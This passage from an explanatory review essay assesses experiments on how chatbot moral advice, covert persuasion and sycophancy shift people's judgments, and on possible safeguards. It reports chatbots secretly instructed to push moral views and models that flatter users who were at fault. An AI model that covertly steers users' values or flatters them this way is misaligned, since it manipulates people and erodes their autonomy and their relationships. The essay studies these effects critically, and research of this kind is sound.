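Each chatbot raised the inclination it argued for, deontological or utilitarian, by more than 0.8 standard deviations and left the other roughly unchanged. After two weeks, 72 percent of the deontological shift and 81 percent of the utilitarian shift remained. The study had no group without a chatbot, but repeating the test would not explain why the two groups, whose chatbots argued for opposite inclinations, still differed clearly at the end.

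Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. That is possible, but the final test used the same 20 dilemmas that participants had discussed and answered two weeks earlier. Some may have remembered their answers, or wanted to stand by them. New dilemmas would have been a better test of whether participants had adopted a principle.

The second experiment, with 274 Americans, did include a group without a chatbot. The deontological chatbot again raised the deontological inclination (by 0.77 standard deviations relative to that group) and this time also lowered the utilitarian inclination by almost as much. The utilitarian chatbot raised the utilitarian inclination by 0.67 standard deviations.

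Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological chatbot strengthened participants' deontological inclination, which reduced their intention to vote for each policy by an estimated 0.2 to 0.5 points or so on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. Because the list includes policies backed by different parties, the researchers think people had become warier of change in general.

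These policy effects are indirect estimates, calculated by multiplying the chatbot's effect on the inclination by the association between that inclination and policy views. Random assignment supports a causal reading of the chatbot's effect but not of the association, because people with strong deontological inclinations may oppose such policies for other reasons, such as religion. An indirect effect can also be statistically significant even when average support for a policy is the same with and without the chatbot. The experiment is good evidence that the chatbots changed answers to moral dilemmas, but weaker evidence that they changed views on policy.

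### Did people fail to notice?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used milder cases, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor work. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. After four of the ratings, they discussed the act for five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. After the other four, they chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

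Among the 47 people who returned for the follow-up, the average rating of acts the chatbot had defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 who had also given low ratings, the average rating of acts it had criticised rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Average ratings barely changed after neutral chats.

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate something a second time. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift using acts from the neutral-chat condition with similarly high or low first ratings. Those ratings held steady in the short run, so drift does not explain the immediate shifts. Over the following two weeks, however, the high ratings in the neutral condition also fell, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same.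 The gap between the two narrowed, so some of the final leniency would probably have appeared without any persuasion. The paper's claim that the effects grew stronger with time is also doubtful, because the final ratings did not differ detectably from those given right after the conversation.

The claim that participants were unaware of the influence has even less support. Teng and colleagues infer it from participants finding the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that someone is arguing for a side and still find them likeable and convincing. It is also unclear what "convincing" meant for a chatbot that talked about pets. The obvious check would have been to ask participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds, and in which direction.

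Ordinary ChatGPT has no secret instruction to win people over to one moral theory. If its answers vary, the pushes in opposite directions should partly cancel out over many questions. A steady bias that chatbots share, such as the preference for "no", will not cancel out, but it is much weaker than the influence of 20 discussions in a row with an advocate for one side. The two-week results are therefore better evidence of what a company or government could do with a chatbot than of what ChatGPT does to its users by accident. None of these experiments measured how long the effect of a single ordinary answer lasts.

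### When the adviser changes its mind

A user who asks ChatGPT twice may get both answers. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied a similar situation with 62 American military cadets, who had done three months of training exercises with either a talking robot or a human as an assistant. The cadets then judged a war scenario with five options, which ranged from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers (6 million deaths) to saving all the soldiers and losing all the civilians (4 million deaths).

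The assistant first recommended minimizing total deaths, and 30 cadets changed their answers. It then recommended minimizing civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again, with 16 returning to exactly their original answers.

This suggests that contradictory advice can undo some of its own effect when the same person hears both sides. It does not show that influence fades with time, because the cadets were responding to opposing advice within one session. The effects also did not cancel completely. Across the whole group, 19 cadets finished more protective of civilians than they had started, and only one finished less protective. Advice to protect the innocent might be more persuasive, as Wolff's results would suggest, or the most recent advice might simply have more influence. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the advice to protect civilians always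 came second.

### Influence without trust

The robot changed the answers of 20 out of 41 cadets, and the human changed those of 10 out of 21. The proportions are almost the same, even though several cadets with a robot denied that it had any moral authority, while nobody questioned the human's capacity for moral reasoning. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." However, the groups are too small to rule out a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction, and the cadets who distrusted the robot may have been the ones who ignored it.

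Ikeda found that neither individuals' trust in the social benefits of AI nor their distrust of its reliability predicted whether they changed their choice after ChatGPT's advice. Fear of making wrong decisions did predict it, with each point on a seven-point scale raising the odds of a change by about 35 percent. However, Ikeda counted a change only when people said they would have chosen differently without the advice, and people in the 2023 study were poor judges of this. People who fear wrong decisions may be more easily influenced, or they may just be more willing to admit it.

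Wolff avoided that problem by comparing the advice with what people actually chose. In his first experiment, acceptance of AI made no detectable difference to how often the two matched, but most of the matches were coincidental, which could have hidden a modest link. When an AI and a human gave opposite advice in his third experiment, people who were more accepting of AI sided with it more often. Trust may matter most when people have to choose between advisers, since a single adviser's argument can persuade even people who don't consider that adviser a moral authority.

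## Why do people follow the advice, and does it undermine their autonomy?

People can follow moral advice because its reasons convince them, or because an adviser has given a verdict. Philosophers worry more about the second, which is called deference. Someone who believes eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so lacks the understanding of why it might be wrong that comes from weighing the arguments. The texts in the 2023 study combined verdicts with reasons, so the same researchers ran a second experiment to separate the two.

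### Advice without an argument

In May 2023, Krügel and colleagues gave 1,269 people the bridge version together with advice for or against pushing the stranger. The advice either included a short argument or gave only a verdict. As before, participants were told that it came from either ChatGPT or a moral advisor.

Among people who saw ChatGPT's name, 70 percent approved of the push after reasoned advice for it and 27 percent after reasoned advice against it. When the advice came without an argument, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. The gap in approval was thus 43 points with an argument and 54 without. If the eight groups were about equal in size, the standard error of that 11-point difference is about 7 points, so chance could explain it. But it is unlikely that arguments increased the advice's effect by more than about 3 points. Arguments also made no difference when the advice was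 attributed to a moral advisor.

In *Justification optional* (2026), the published version of their paper, Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice "might" offer an easy way out of a dilemma. A person who must choose between killing one man and letting five die could stop deliberating once somebody else has answered, and find a justification afterwards.

Participants also rated how plausible the advice was and how much authority the adviser had. These ratings can show whether people who follow advice think well of it, but not whether they followed it because it seemed plausible or called it plausible because they had followed it. The random assignment of arguments provides better evidence because it doesn't rely on people's accounts of themselves.

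That evidence shows that the printed arguments were unnecessary, but not that people ignored reasons. The bridge story already contains the main considerations, so a bare "yes" may direct a reader's attention to the five people saved, and a further sentence about the value of their lives then adds nothing. To test the escape explanation, researchers would have to compare hard dilemmas with easy ones, or ask people whether the advice was a relief.

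### A laptop, an uncle and an absurd chatbot

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, turned to everyday conflicts. In one, a person has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would fetch $300 online. Participants in Britain marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

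In the first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o on six such dilemmas. Half believed it came from GPT-4o, and half believed it came from Frederick Shields, a fictitious man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice under one label, and about 15 points more selfish under the other. Participants rated the human as more reliable (58 against 51 out of 100) but didn't follow his advice detectably more. With so few participants, a true difference of ten points in either direction remains possible.

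The second study tested whether an adviser's record matters. The 490 participants judged a dilemma, asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions, and then judged the dilemma again after reading its advice. For half of them, the researchers had told the chatbot to give useless answers. One participant who asked about lazy teammates was told that the team should perform interpretive dance every day and keep at least three kinds of potted plants. Participants rated this version at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the competent one.

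The final advice was equally sensible in both groups, and the chatbot's record made no detectable difference to its influence. Selfish advice moved judgments by about 18 points whether the chatbot had been competent or ridiculous. Altruistic advice moved them by 6 points after a good record and 11 after a bad one. However, the bad chatbot's rating recovered to about 1 once people had read its sensible final answer, so the study doesn't rule out that they deferred to it because it now seemed sound.

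In the third study, 663 people received only selfish advice, with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. One absurd reason was that laptops can become sentient and resent a low price. Judgments moved 7 points toward the selfish option after advice without reasons and about 10 points (calculated from the published averages) after advice with good reasons. After advice with absurd reasons, they moved 7 points away from it. The researchers had not predicted this reversal, so it needs to be replicated, but the absurd reasons clearly made the advice less effective.

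Landes and colleagues conclude that good reasons were no more persuasive than none, but their data are less decisive. The 3-point difference was not significant, but the results are compatible with a true difference of up to 7 points, which would double the effect of the bare recommendation. The text without reasons also repeated that the laptop could sell for $300, which is the main reason for breaking the promise. The two experiments together make a stronger case for deference, because Krügel and colleagues found no benefit from arguments even though the advice in their experiment had a much larger effect.

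The most likely explanation, proposed by Landes and colleagues, is that people put little effort into evaluating advice but do check whether it "seems good enough." They then adopt it, at least in part, unless something looks wrong.

### Is the resulting judgment still one's own?

A person is autonomous in their moral judgments when they hold them for reasons they recognise and would stand by. The experiments support an argument that chatbot advice undermines this:

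1. The advice could as easily have pointed the other way.
2. People do not follow it for its reasons.
3. They do not notice its influence.
4. So the judgment they end up with is less their own.

The experiments assigned the direction of the advice at random, so it could have pointed the other way. Outside the experiments, this was also true of ChatGPT's advice in December 2022, but it is less true of newer models, many of which have fairly stable leanings when they answer in their own words. Chance also undermines autonomy less than it seems to, because it matters only if the person wasn't persuaded by reasons. A student may become a vegetarian because the library had one book and not another, but the view is still the student's own if the book's arguments persuaded them.

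The crux is therefore whether the reasons influenced people, and the evidence on this is good but incomplete. Advice without reasons swayed people about as much as advice with reasons, yet people resisted advice backed by absurd reasons, so they were exercising some judgment. Deference can also be sensible when an adviser is reliable and the user is not. A chatbot that gives opposite answers to the same question is not reliable, but the users in these experiments saw only one answer and had no way to know this.

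The third study by Landes and colleagues adds evidence on whether people are aware of the advice's influence, which a disputed 2023 test also examined. Participants were about equally likely to say they would have answered the same regardless of the advice, whether they had read good reasons, absurd ones or none. Yet their judgments had moved by different amounts and even in different directions. They also reported more rethinking after good reasons than after none, though their judgments shifted similarly in both cases. People evidently have a poor sense of how advice affects them. But a shift of 7 points on a 100-point slider often leaves someone on the same side, so they can fairly say their answer is unchanged.

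The conclusion therefore holds for only some users. Most people did not reverse their view of the laptop, and many who read about the bridge may not have had a settled view beforehand. A better test would be to tell participants afterwards that other people had received the opposite advice, and ask whether they still stood by their judgment. Those who did would have made the judgment their own, even if it first came from ChatGPT.

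Human advice raises the same problem. In most of these experiments, whether the advice was labeled as coming from a chatbot or a person made little or no detectable difference, and Krügel and colleagues accept that the weakness lies in how people take advice, whoever gives it. Chatbots therefore did not create the problem, but it may still be harmful. The experiments don't establish that real friends and priests are as persuasive as chatbots, because an AI wrote most of the "human" advice. Chatbots also give verdicts at any hour on any subject, so people may defer more often even if each piece of advice is no more powerful.

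### Would consistent advice be better?

In their 2023 preprint, Krügel and colleagues thought that consistent advice might improve users' judgments, since people often hold contradictory moral beliefs. At least users would no longer get opposite answers to the same moral question by chance.

But if people defer to a chatbot, consistent advice also pushes their judgments in the same direction. Suppose a million people face a choice like those in Wolff's everyday dilemmas and respond as his participants did. Without advice, about 370,000 choose selfishly. If a chatbot takes each side half the time, about 405,000 do, and if it always takes the selfish side, 500,000 do. The inconsistent chatbot makes individual judgments more arbitrary, but it changes the total by only about 35,000, compared with about 130,000 for the consistent one.

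Consistent advice would push all users the same way, which could be good if the advice is right, but consistency doesn't make it right. The models' shared preference for inaction and for the word "no", which Dolan describes, is a consistent bias that nobody chose on moral grounds. Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor would avoid this uniform push by applying each user's own values. But it would have to learn those values from the user, and a chatbot that follows the user's lead can end up merely agreeing.

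### Advice that sides with the user

Sycophancy is excessive agreement, flattery and validation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common it is. They gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51 percent of cases.

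They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in such a post and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a live chatbot over eight turns. All three measured, on seven-point scales, how strongly people felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

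| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varied source label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences between the average ratings after a sycophantic reply and after a critical one. Neither making the tone warmer or more mechanical nor attributing the reply to a human detectably changed these judgments. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 percent after a sycophantic one, possibly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

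Every participant met either an endorsing or a critical adviser, so the study cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group because people often read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, the researchers had no independent verdict on who was at fault, so some participants who became more certain may have been right. The ratings measure what people intended to do just after the chat, not whether they apologised.

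Even so, these experiments matter more for ordinary users than the trolley dilemma does, because the conflicts were real and the flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. The threat to autonomy is also different, because a sycophantic chatbot leaves people with the view they already had, without the objection that might have changed it. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were about 13 percent more inclined to use it again, so companies have little commercial reason to make chatbots less sycophantic.

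### What could protect users?

Telling people that their adviser is a chatbot is the most studied remedy. Users have a right to know, but most of the evidence suggests that telling them does little to protect them from the chatbot's influence. Disclosure may have weakened the bridge effect in 2023, but it made no detectable difference in the first study by Landes and colleagues or in the one by Cheng and colleagues, although people trusted the AI less in both. Even people who had seen a chatbot fail were still influenced by its next sensible answer. The original researchers had reached a similar view before ChatGPT existed. Their paper *Zombies in the loop* (2022) examined ethical advice from AI systems that users had reason to distrust. *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023), a seminar summing up that line of work, called the human in the loop, a person who keeps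 the final say over an AI's recommendation, "a placebo rather than a panacea".

In 2023 the researchers proposed that chatbots either refuse to answer moral questions or set out all sides, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think*. A refusal gives users no verdict to follow, but the chatbot can refuse only when it detects that a question is moral. Refusing also withholds help from people who would have weighed the reasons properly.

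Giving both sides looks more promising, because advice seems to persuade mainly through its verdict, and a balanced answer doesn't give one. The evidence for this is indirect. Opposing pieces of advice partly offset each other among Wolff's participants and the military cadets, but neither experiment tested a single balanced answer. In personal quarrels, where neutrality often looks like approval, a list of considerations may also fail to tell users what they least want to hear.

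Lara and Deckers' Socratic assistant goes further and asks the user to supply the reasons. If the problem is that users defer to the chatbot, this remedy addresses it most directly, but none of these experiments tested it. Conversation alone doesn't protect users' autonomy. The chatbots programmed with one ethical view shifted people's judgments for weeks through discussion, and an assistant that asks questions can steer users by choosing which ones to ask. People who want a quick way out of a dilemma may also dislike an adviser that makes them work through it themselves.

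Krügel and colleagues favour education as the remedy. They first called for digital literacy, an understanding of what chatbots are and how they fail. After finding that advice without arguments also swayed people when it was attributed to a human, they added ethical literacy, the ability to think a moral problem through. In his interview with the University of Southern Denmark, Ostermaier suggested asking a chatbot for the arguments against its own advice, and starting such training at school. These measures are cheap and sensible, but the experiments did not test whether they work. The effects of sycophancy persisted when Cheng and colleagues accounted for people's familiarity with AI, so experience with chatbots is probably not enough.

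Developers' own rules favor balance. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 edition of its rules for its models, says the models should help users make their own best decisions and discuss sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says OpenAI does not want to adjudicate morality broadly and promises that the company will never use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. OpenAI last revised the rules on 18 August 2026, and the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention contested moral questions.

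Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its model Claude to have, including good values of its own. According to Lawfare, the document prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, meaning that Claude should present balanced perspectives and not advocate. Anthropic also says, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, that it cares less about Claude's ethical theorising than about Claude knowing how to be ethical in a specific situation.

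These rules are statements of intent, and models can depart from them. OpenAI's promise about hidden instructions covers its own products, but the *Model Spec* (2025) lets outside developers override some of the defaults. Rules about contested public issues also don't cover much of everyday life, such as whether to keep a promise to an uncle. A chatbot can follow a rule against sharing opinions on abortion and still tell every user what to do about the laptop.
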